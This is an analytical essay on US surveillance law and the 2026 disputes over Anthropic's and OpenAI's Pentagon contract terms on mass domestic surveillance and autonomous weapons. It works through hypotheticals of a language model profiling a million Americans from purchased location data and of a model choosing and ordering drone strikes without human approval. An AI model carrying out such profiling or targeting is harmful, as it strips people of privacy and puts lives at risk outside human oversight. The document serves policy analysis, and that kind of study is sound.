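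***Carpenter v. United States*** (2018) narrowed the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records from phone companies, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search that required a warrant. The majority reasoned that location records reveal a person's private life in great detail, and that people don't really volunteer them, because a phone creates them whenever it is on. The Court called its decision narrow. It did not address data that the government buys, and it expressly left aside collection for national security.

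The **Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act** (FISA) of 1978 covers surveillance inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. To wiretap someone there, an agency usually needs an order from a special court that meets in secret. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, has allowed agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including their correspondence with Americans, without individual warrants. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government also used another part of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. Congress ended that program in 2015.

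**Executive Order 12333**, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not cover. It lets agencies collect information about Americans for authorized purposes without a judge's approval, under procedures that the attorney general approves. Laperruque, a surveillance lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists several programs under the order that collected data on millions of people.

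The **Posse Comitatus Act** of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act is the best-known exception. The ban applies to soldiers who act as police, for instance by making arrests, and does not cover what data the military may hold.

### An agency buys the locations of a million Americans

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency pays a data broker for a year of location records from a million phones in the United States. The records identify each phone by an advertising ID instead of a name, but a phone's overnight location usually reveals who owns it. The agency then has a language model write a profile of each person, listing their home, job, place of worship, medical visits, regular companions and any protests they attended.

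If the agency had demanded the same records from phone companies as part of a criminal investigation, *Carpenter* would have required warrants, and no judge could find probable cause against a million people at once. The phone companies could not have volunteered the records either, because a 1986 statute generally forbids them to give customer data to the government without legal process. That statute doesn't cover most data brokers, who get their data from apps and advertisers.

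The government treats purchased data differently. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data. The argument is that an agency compels nobody when it buys what any company could buy. But the Court in *Carpenter* relied largely on how much location records reveal, and they reveal just as much after a sale, so a court could reasonably extend the ruling to purchases. Laperruque writes that no independent court has ruled on whether these purchases are legal, and that the executive branch has not published its legal reasoning. Few people could challenge a purchase in court, since they rarely find out that an agency has bought their data.

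FISA probably doesn't stop an agency from buying data, because it mainly regulates interception and compelled disclosure, and a willing sale involves neither. Executive Order 12333 does apply, so the agency needs an authorized intelligence purpose and must follow rules on how long it keeps the data and who sees it. An analyst who looked up a former partner would break those rules. But the Pentagon's procedures under the order count information as publicly available if the public can buy it, which makes it easier to collect.

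An agency can also acquire this much data on Americans without setting out to. Agencies generally treat Americans' records in a bulk purchase as "incidental" to a foreign intelligence purpose. Laperruque gives the example of the Muslim prayer app whose location data US Special Operations Command bought. If only 1% of the app's 98 million users were Americans, the military acquired location records on nearly a million Americans, and it could still say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

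The law restricts the profiles even less. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that view, the model's work on the million records is not surveillance. The strongest obstacle may be the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The lists of protests and places of worship seem to fall under that ban, although the act has an exception for authorized law enforcement activity.

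Other laws could apply to how the profiles are used. If soldiers arrested people based on the profiles, the Posse Comitatus Act would apply, unless an exception covered the operation. It would not apply if analysts only wrote threat assessments before troops deployed to an American city, one of the uses Laperruque worries about. The act also does not restrict civilian agencies such as the FBI.

These laws therefore leave the widest gap after an agency buys records and before it acts against a particular person. None of them requires new approval when the agency starts using a language model to read those records.

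### Is mass surveillance already illegal?

During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If both claims are true, Anthropic's two bans would not hinder the military, but would also be unnecessary.

The statement on surveillance is true of some methods, since the government may not wiretap the whole population or force phone companies to hand over everyone's location history. It is much more doubtful when applied to results, because the profiles in the example would look like mass surveillance to most people, and the Pentagon considers the purchases used to build them lawful. Anthropic's Amodei makes this point when he argues that the law has not caught up with AI.

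Laperruque agrees that the law does not prevent mass surveillance, and argues that the Pentagon must believe some of it is lawful, because it insisted on "any lawful purpose" and rejected a ban on mass surveillance. That doesn't quite follow, because Hegseth also objected on principle to a supplier limiting the military, and might have rejected a ban on something the Pentagon never planned to do. The government's purchases are better evidence, because they show what it already considers legal.

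The statement on weapons is similarly ambiguous. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for targets in a chosen area is involved in its use, so the Pentagon could field a fully autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and still truthfully say that it has no weapons without human involvement. Anthropic objects to such weapons mainly because it doubts their reliability, not because of a gap in the law.

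Secret legal opinions make it harder to rely on current law as a limit. Laperruque recalls memos from 2001 in which Justice Department lawyers concluded that the government could legally conduct dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the department withdrew them as unsound. During that time, a company that had promised to allow every lawful use would have had little basis for refusing to support the surveillance, and might never have seen the memos.

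The June memorandum doesn't fix that problem. It bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which permits any surveillance that the executive branch has authorized and considers lawful. The privacy group EPIC called the memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights.

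## What exactly does Anthropic refuse, and why those two uses?

Anthropic has worded its two bans in different ways. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for Pentagon users has always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court was quoting a filing that describes the policy, so the policy's own wording may be longer. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei called the two banned uses "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He defined the weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically.

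These differences in wording could change what is banned. "Mass surveillance of Americans" covers US citizens living in Paris but perhaps not foreign students in Texas, while "domestic" covers the students but perhaps not the citizens in Paris. A model in a data center might choose people to kill and pass their positions to ordinary missiles. That would fit "lethal autonomous warfare" better than "fully autonomous weapon", because the missiles would not select their own targets.

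The word "entirely" also narrows the weapons ban. The operator of a supervised weapon is arguably still in the loop, so Anthropic may not object to such weapons, although Directive 3000.09 counts them as autonomous. Neither version defines how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass".

### What Anthropic allowed

The military could still use Claude for many other purposes. Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, and Amodei also mentioned simulations and operational planning. He supported lawful counterintelligence too, which can involve investigating people inside the United States.

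Anthropic also agreed to work close to combat. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the military. The intended applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

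It is less clear whether the policy allowed partially autonomous weapons. Amodei supports their use, but the court did not list them among the permitted uses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications. If so, the ban still allowed analysis that supports a strike, since the military was already using Claude inside Maven.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He said in a podcast interview that he read the contracts when he took over the department's AI work and found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on battlefield management and on defending against a missile attack. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed the interview in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.

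These accounts are consistent if the older terms were much stricter than the ones Anthropic later offered. The court treats it as undisputed that Anthropic agreed during the negotiations to drop all but two of its restrictions. Partially autonomous weapons may therefore have been prohibited under the old terms and allowed under the new ones.

### The case against mass surveillance

Anthropic argues against domestic surveillance on democratic grounds. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned that a powerful AI could read billions of conversations, "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*, 2026). Opponents of a government need to find each other and organize before they are strong enough to be safe, so a government that could spot them at that stage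 could stop most opposition without banning it. In the essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against such abuses within democracies.

Anthropic also argues that the law doesn't prevent domestic mass surveillance. It told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei's main example is the government's purchases of commercial data. In emails to Michael that a court released in June, he rejected the "all lawful uses" standard because US law allows domestic surveillance (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*).

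Congress could close the legal gap, for example by requiring a warrant for purchased data. Amodei would still object in principle, but Anthropic's ban would then restrict the Pentagon little more than the law already did.

Anthropic also gave a technical reason, warning that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An analyst who asked about one foreign suspect, for example, might also receive profiles of the suspect's American relatives. This would be a reason for caution even if the analyst meant no harm, but it can't justify the refusal on its own, because a more accurate model would be better at finding dissidents.

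Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in its challenge to the supply-chain designation, stretches the technical case further by arguing that Claude was "not safe" for domestic mass surveillance. The reason it gives is legal rather than technical: legal frameworks fail to account for what AI can do with so much information. The company had reason to present both bans as safety judgments, since a court or a customer may respect a developer's technical knowledge more than its politics.

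### The case against fully autonomous weapons

In the February statement, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objects to powering them with present models, which he calls "simply not reliable enough", and says Anthropic will not knowingly sell a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk.

The court's order explains that language models are unreliable because they can produce answers that diverge from what their developers wanted or that reflect mistaken judgments in their training data. The risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. In an office, someone may notice that a model has misread a report before anyone relies on it, but a weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can fire before anyone sees the error.

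Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons rests on concerns about oversight as well as reliability. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but Amodei says the department did not accept. He also wrote that without proper oversight, these weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". A more accurate model would not supply those guardrails by itself. Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be, or who would decide that it was reliable enough.

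His emphasis also depended on his audience. On 15 January he emailed Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits, justifying them on technical grounds. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

In the essay published the same month, however, Amodei discussed autonomous weapons together with surveillance as possible means of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better models would make that danger worse, because a government with reliable robot weapons would need fewer soldiers willing to obey it. The two arguments are compatible, but the email suggests that Anthropic could lift the ban after enough testing, while the essay's reasoning would also require restrictions on who could command such weapons and against whom they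 could be used.

### What Anthropic offered the Pentagon

The negotiations over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, began in September 2025. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. From early December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

The best-known dispute of these months is about whether the Pentagon would have had to phone Anthropic before using Claude to stop a missile attack. At a meeting on 4 December, Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. In the podcast interview, he said he had described a two-minute window and that Anthropic's answer was "call me". He later said in a sworn court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company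 in real time to get an exception.

An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defense and similar uses (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). People familiar with the company's view told Albergotti that it had offered a specific exception for missile defense. In February, Amodei told Hegseth again that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense.

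Both sides could be partly right, since Michael describes a spoken answer and the spokesman described written drafts. Michael also recalled asking about a drone swarm attacking a base with a thousand sleeping soldiers, and being told "I think we could work on that". It sounds as if people were making up exceptions as the questions came, and one of them could have suggested a call without proposing it as a contract term. Michael says 20 people heard the answer. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and a clause that allowed missile defense in advance would have made the call unnecessary.

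Amodei had hoped to separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. In January Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between the two. He had a point, because the same interceptor can protect a city or an invading army. But the exception Anthropic offered was close to one already in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

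Surveillance was harder to settle by listing exceptions, because the two sides disagreed about whether buying commercial data counted as surveillance. If the contract had banned "mass surveillance" without mentioning purchased data, both sides could have signed it and later disagreed about whether an agency had broken it. Explicitly banning the purchases would have required the Pentagon to give up something it considers legal.

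By late February the drafts had not resolved the issue. Amodei wrote to Michael that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Anthropic publicly complained that the supposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). For example, a term letting the department depart from a ban whenever it judged this necessary would have had that effect.

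The two sides may still have been close. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, Michael sent Amodei new language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal. The two sides never reached one, and in October Michael said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

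### Why protect only Americans?

Neither exception would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to build profiles of millions of Germans or Nigerians, as long as the work counted as lawful foreign intelligence. This is awkward for a company that says it wants AI to benefit humanity. Anthropic forbids its ordinary customers from tracking people of any nationality without their consent.

The best defense of limiting the ban to domestic surveillance is that a government has far more power over the people it rules than over foreigners. An American agency that identifies a protest organizer in Ohio can have that person arrested or audited, but it can do much less to an organizer in Lagos. Amodei's argument is about citizens keeping control of their own government, and foreign intelligence doesn't threaten that control as directly. The limit is also practical, because an intelligence agency would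 have little use for a model that refused to help it watch foreigners.

These points explain why domestic surveillance is worse, but they don't show that mass surveillance of foreigners is acceptable, and Amodei doesn't argue that it is in his February statement. The distinction is also hard to apply, because data collected for foreign intelligence often includes Americans, as the location data from the Muslim prayer app probably did. An analyst could have Claude search such records for a foreign target without breaking the ban, then use the same records to map the movements of American users.

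### Is one ban a principle and the other only a delay?

Anthropic seems to reject mass surveillance permanently but fully autonomous weapons only for now. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person will find the weapons ban too weak, since Anthropic has offered to help make such weapons work. The Pentagon's objection is that the military already tests its weapons and can judge for itself whether a model is reliable enough.

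Anthropic replies to the Pentagon that it knows how its models fail. That is a good reason for the military to listen, but a weaker reason for the company to make the final decision, because Pentagon testers can try a model in realistic conditions that Anthropic never sees. The danger to third parties is a better argument for the company. A commander may accept the risk that a weapon will fail, but the civilians near its target have not, and a supplier can reasonably refuse to help impose that risk on them.

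The two bans also differ less than they seem to. The case against surveillance depends partly on laws that Congress could change, and the case against autonomous weapons depends partly on human judgment and oversight. When Anthropic told the court that giving up its usage limits would contradict its "deeply held values", it did not restrict that claim to surveillance.

### Should a supplier set terms for an elected government?

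Michael compared Claude to a military aircraft. When the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, he said, the maker doesn't tell the Pentagon where to fly it. In his memorandum recommending the supply-chain designation, he complained that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Another official told Albergotti that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons as such, adding, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

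CDR Salamander once had to plan around troops at the NATO-led force's headquarters in Kabul whose countries had sent them on condition that they did not fight. A district might have 2,500 soldiers on paper, but only 100 who could go on combat missions. A commander who has to remember what each AI model is allowed to do would face a milder version of the same problem.

Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A commander who knows in advance that Claude may not run a fully autonomous drone can plan to use something else, and never needs Anthropic's permission during a battle. This works less well when it is unclear whether the ban covers a use, as with supervised weapons or purchased data, because someone would have to interpret the ban, possibly in a hurry.

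The Pentagon also suspected that Anthropic wanted to judge individual operations. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Maduro, and that an alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern. The court, apparently discussing the same episode, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to the use. One employee's question is weak evidence that the company wanted a veto over operations, though officers understandably disliked it.

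Michael's comparison with a plane works better against the surveillance ban than against the weapons ban. Aircraft makers set limits on speed and load, and the weapons ban resembles such a limit, except that an air force can exceed a plane's limits at its own risk. The surveillance ban has no such parallel, because Anthropic mainly objects to what the government might do with a model that worked perfectly. That is a political judgment that voters never asked the company to make. But voters have not clearly approved the surveillance either, since Congress has never voted to let agencies profile the whole population from purchased data.

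Some critics of both sides think neither should make the decision. Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that the deeper problem was "bilateral haggling" between a defense secretary and a start-up's chief executive over rules that Congress should set. Amodei also wants Congress to act, according to the introduction to a February interview transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Congress might, however, permit what Anthropic refuses. The company could still decline to sell, but it could no longer argue that the law had not caught up.

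## Do OpenAI's terms prohibit the same things?

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and said it had kept the same two red lines. Its published terms are weaker than Anthropic's. The February contract allowed almost anything that the law and Pentagon policy allow. A March amendment went further than the law by banning deliberate surveillance of Americans with purchased data, though it left large loopholes. OpenAI has not published a similar improvement to its terms on weapons, and its July 2026 principles do not rule out autonomous weapons that Anthropic refuses to power.

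### The February red lines and the clauses behind them

OpenAI's descriptions of its limits kept changing. Shortly before the deal, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company would ask for a contract covering every use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of the exceptions. Those terms would have allowed any use that was both legal and technically feasible from a data center, including some that Anthropic bans.

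When Altman announced the deal on X, the weapons limit had become "human responsibility for the use of force", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, so this wording did not ban autonomous weapons. The next day's blog post was stricter, ruling out any use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". A spokesperson later shortened the red lines to "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", in a statement quoted by NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. Caitlin Kalinowski, the leader who resigned, wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation.

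The blog post also quoted parts of the contract. The clauses are narrower than the red lines in the same post:

| OpenAI's red line | What the published clause prohibits |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" |
| No directing autonomous weapons systems | Using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
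| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | Letting the model take over other "high-stakes decisions" that a human must approve under the same laws and policies |

The contract begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, object to treating the last phrase as an extra limit, because no such protocols exist yet and the military could presumably write its own. A State Department official described the contract as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

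The weapons clause has two qualifiers. One of them, "independently," could allow a model to direct an autonomous weapon on a person's orders. In the drone-swarm contest described earlier, one entry would use an OpenAI model to translate a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones. That might count as directing autonomous weapons under the red line, but the Pentagon could argue that the model was not acting independently.

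The other qualifier matters more, because it limits the clause to cases where existing rules require "human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, which a decision to launch can satisfy. It is hard to think of a weapon that the clause forbids but the Pentagon's own rules allow. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, concludes that the contract's wording does nothing to prevent autonomous weapons. That is slightly overstated, because the clause could give OpenAI grounds to claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon broke its own directive.

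The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness. If no law or policy requires a person to approve a citizen's "social credit" score, the clause doesn't stop a model from assigning one.

The surveillance clause prohibits only "unconstrained" surveillance, and almost any rule is a constraint, including the limits on storage and access already placed on intelligence agencies by Executive Order 12333. The digital rights group EFF asked what the word means "and according to whom", and called such terms "weasel words". The clause also covers only "private information", while the Pentagon's procedures treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available. Another sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", which restates existing law.

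US law doesn't stop an agency from having AI analyze purchased data in bulk, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). But Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's contract did not permit analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. When someone asked which clause prevented it, Barak answered that the two sides' lawyers shared this interpretation.

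Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, gave a worse answer when a user on X asked whether the Pentagon could use the models to collect or analyze commercially available data at scale. She replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* pointed out that the Pentagon thinks it has that authority and has bought such data for years. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, they would have seen little need to ask for an explicit ban.

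Howard and Versweyveld quote an OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, who described the published text as "all lawful use" followed by "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Gao.

### Does the contract freeze the law?

A limit that depends on law and policy can weaken if the law or policy changes. OpenAI responded that its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the government later changes them. Mulligan said on X that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. The effect of later changes became an urgent question in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09.

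The published text gives this claim little support. Its only dated reference is to the directive of 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of the directive, not a promise to keep following it. A court could read it as a contractual duty to test, since it uses "must". But the sentence doesn't mention human control, and the clause about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

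Howard and Versweyveld also rely on a series of Supreme Court cases. In one, a railroad had given an injured couple free passes for life in 1871, and Congress banned free passes in 1906. The Court ruled in 1911 that the railroad no longer had to honor them. The ruling shows that a contract can't protect anyone from a stricter law, but the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will become looser. If Congress or the Pentagon permits a new use of AI, the military can still keep an earlier promise not to use OpenAI's model that way, without taking any power away from Congress.

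*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is more relevant, because the Court read savings banks' promise to regulators to comply with "all applicable statutes" as including statutes passed later. By the same reasoning, "applicable law" in OpenAI's contract would mean the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model. But the Court also held the government liable for breaking its own promises to the banks, so parties can agree in advance on who bears the cost if the law changes.

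A freezing or stabilization clause is a standard way to ensure that only the laws in force at signing govern a contract. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI's published text has none. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government, because the government is generally not liable when its public and general acts disrupt its own contracts. A revised weapons directive might or might not count as such an act.

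OpenAI may have unpublished terms that support its reading. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that outsiders can't assess how the freeze would work without the full agreement. But OpenAI chose which clauses to publish when it was under pressure to prove its reading, and would presumably have included a freezing clause if it had one. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the published text binds the Pentagon only to the law and to policies it can change "whenever it wants".

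Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the rules of February 2026 would also preserve the gaps in those rules. The 2023 directive lets senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons, and no court had ruled against buying Americans' location data. A freeze would help mainly if a new directive dropped the requirement for human judgment or weakened testing.

### The March amendment

OpenAI changed the surveillance terms within three days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Altman approached Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract, and admitted that rushing the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reported that the parties had by then agreed on the language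 but had not formally signed it.

Under the new text, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws such as the Fourth Amendment and FISA. The text also includes the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

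The March text is an improvement. Suppose US Special Operations Command used an OpenAI model to profile the owners of a million American phones from purchased records, as in the earlier example. Under the February text, the Pentagon could have argued that the records were not private and that its own rules constrained the monitoring. The March text explicitly covers purchased data, and profiling a million people in the United States would be hard to describe as accidental. Bullock, who had dismissed the February wording, thought the new language was significantly better on surveillance.

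The case is harder if the command buys location data from around the world to look for foreign fighters, knowing that the data will include many Americans. Laperruque argues that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could exempt such incidental collection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on AI told The Intercept that the qualifier was a "get out of jail free card." The concern has a precedent. In 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. He said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the agency was routinely collecting such data.

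Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks the qualifier may "swallow the prohibition", because the Pentagon could comply by describing a task differently, even if the model still produced the same information about Americans. She suggests defining surveillance to include outputs the user could have foreseen, or adding controls that apply whenever such outputs appear.

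An analyst might also search the worldwide data for a particular American. The search would be deliberate, but the government would not call it surveillance, because it already holds the data. Laperruque is encouraged that the amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data, but notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether the contract defines "tracking" or "monitoring". Carson suggests that both words could imply watching someone over time, so a single question about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip might not count as either. That reading seems strained for a clause meant to cover the use of purchased records, but the Pentagon would initially decide whether to adopt it.

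The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", are also ambiguous. They could give a reason for the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Taken literally, the rest of the sentence bans domestic surveillance of even one American, including a suspected spy whom a court has allowed the government to wiretap. The Pentagon is unlikely to have meant that, so it has a reason to prefer the narrower reading. But that reading would make the reference to purchased data nearly pointless, because the Pentagon considers buying such data legal.

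The phrase "the Department understands" may be weaker than a plain prohibition, as Carson points out. But it puts the Pentagon's interpretation in writing, which would make it awkward for its lawyers to argue the opposite later.

The amendment protects fewer people than either version of Anthropic's ban. It covers only "domestic" surveillance of US persons and nationals. Under FISA, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. A foreign student in Texas may not qualify as a US person, and surveillance of an American living in Paris may not count as domestic.

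### Are the intelligence agencies excluded?

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This could matter more than the wording of the ban, because these agencies have extensive surveillance powers and buy a lot of data. Laperruque calls the restriction meaningful, but asks whether intelligence staff in a joint task force could use the system, or get another military unit to run requests for them.

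OpenAI has not published a clause containing the exclusion. Carson, who co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract had such a clause. He reasoned that it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence analysis for the war in Iran. This is an inference, and OpenAI might have accepted that restriction to calm its critics.

The company doesn't object to such work in principle. Mulligan wrote that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place". In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, but testing a model is different from using it to analyze intelligence. The official also didn't name the participating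 companies, so the remark doesn't show that OpenAI's exclusion has ended.

### Why did the Pentagon accept these terms?

The Pentagon had just refused to let Anthropic write a surveillance ban into its contract. A Pentagon official told Axios that the department's willingness to add the new language showed that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused the company of "personal vendettas".

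Tillipman has a better explanation. Anthropic wanted prohibitions in its own words, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets, so the government could present OpenAI's terms as an agreement instead of a constraint. This fits the February text well but the March amendment less well, because the Pentagon seems to give up something it considers lawful in the sentence about purchased data.

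Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake" and want the publicity, or might understand the contract differently than the Pentagon does. The second possibility is more dangerous, because neither side would discover the disagreement until the military wanted to do something OpenAI thought it had ruled out.

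### The July principles

The March amendment did not address weapons. OpenAI returned to the subject on 8 July, when it published principles for all its national security and law enforcement work. These have a broader purpose than a contract clause, setting out which governments OpenAI prefers to work with, which uses it won't support, and how it will decide difficult cases.

The principles describe mass domestic surveillance by listing what OpenAI will not support: "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people inside the country, inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them, retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and fabricating evidence. The ban protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so it covers the foreign student in Texas. It also applies to other governments, so a British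 agency could not use the models for mass surveillance of people in Britain.

OpenAI names analysis as well as collection, and so rejects the argument that searching existing data can't be surveillance. The list also drops "intentionally", but it brings back "unconstrained" and adds "unauthorized". If the military buys a million location records for an approved intelligence purpose and follows its rules on storing them, the collection is neither unauthorized nor unconstrained. An analyst could then infer from the data that someone attends a mosque, and the rule on sensitive traits would apply only if the government used that inference against the person. The March amendment is clearer about purchased data, if it is in force.

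On weapons, OpenAI will not support systems that identify, select and engage targets without appropriate human authorization and "human-defined operational parameters". It says appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the conditions for using the system, such as the type of target, the duration and the area. This closely follows Directive 3000.09, which also focuses on the commander's judgment and limits of time and place.

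The principles are stricter than the directive in other respects. OpenAI wants human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. It requires "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting, even if a person approves each strike. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover such systems. OpenAI's principles therefore give it at least some basis for refusing a version of Maven in which officers merely click through thousands of recommendations. But they set no minimum time per decision, and requiring scrutiny does not commit OpenAI to refusing.

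The principles also go further than the February contract on decisions about individuals. They prohibit automated systems from determining, for example, that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, detention or surveillance. This applies even where the law does not require a human to approve the decision.

### Are the principles consistent with the February ban?

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies its principles to the company's existing Pentagon work. It restates the February red lines as "contractual restrictions" and calls them "consistent with the principles we are sharing today".

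Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm into a ten-square-mile area for one hour to attack only tanks. An OpenAI model in a data center stays connected to the drones, chooses each tank and orders the attack without human approval. The model is directing autonomous weapons, so the red line forbids this use. Under the July principles, OpenAI could support it after a strict review, because the commander chose the type of target, the duration and the area. Anthropic would refuse, because no human takes part in selecting or attacking the individual tanks.

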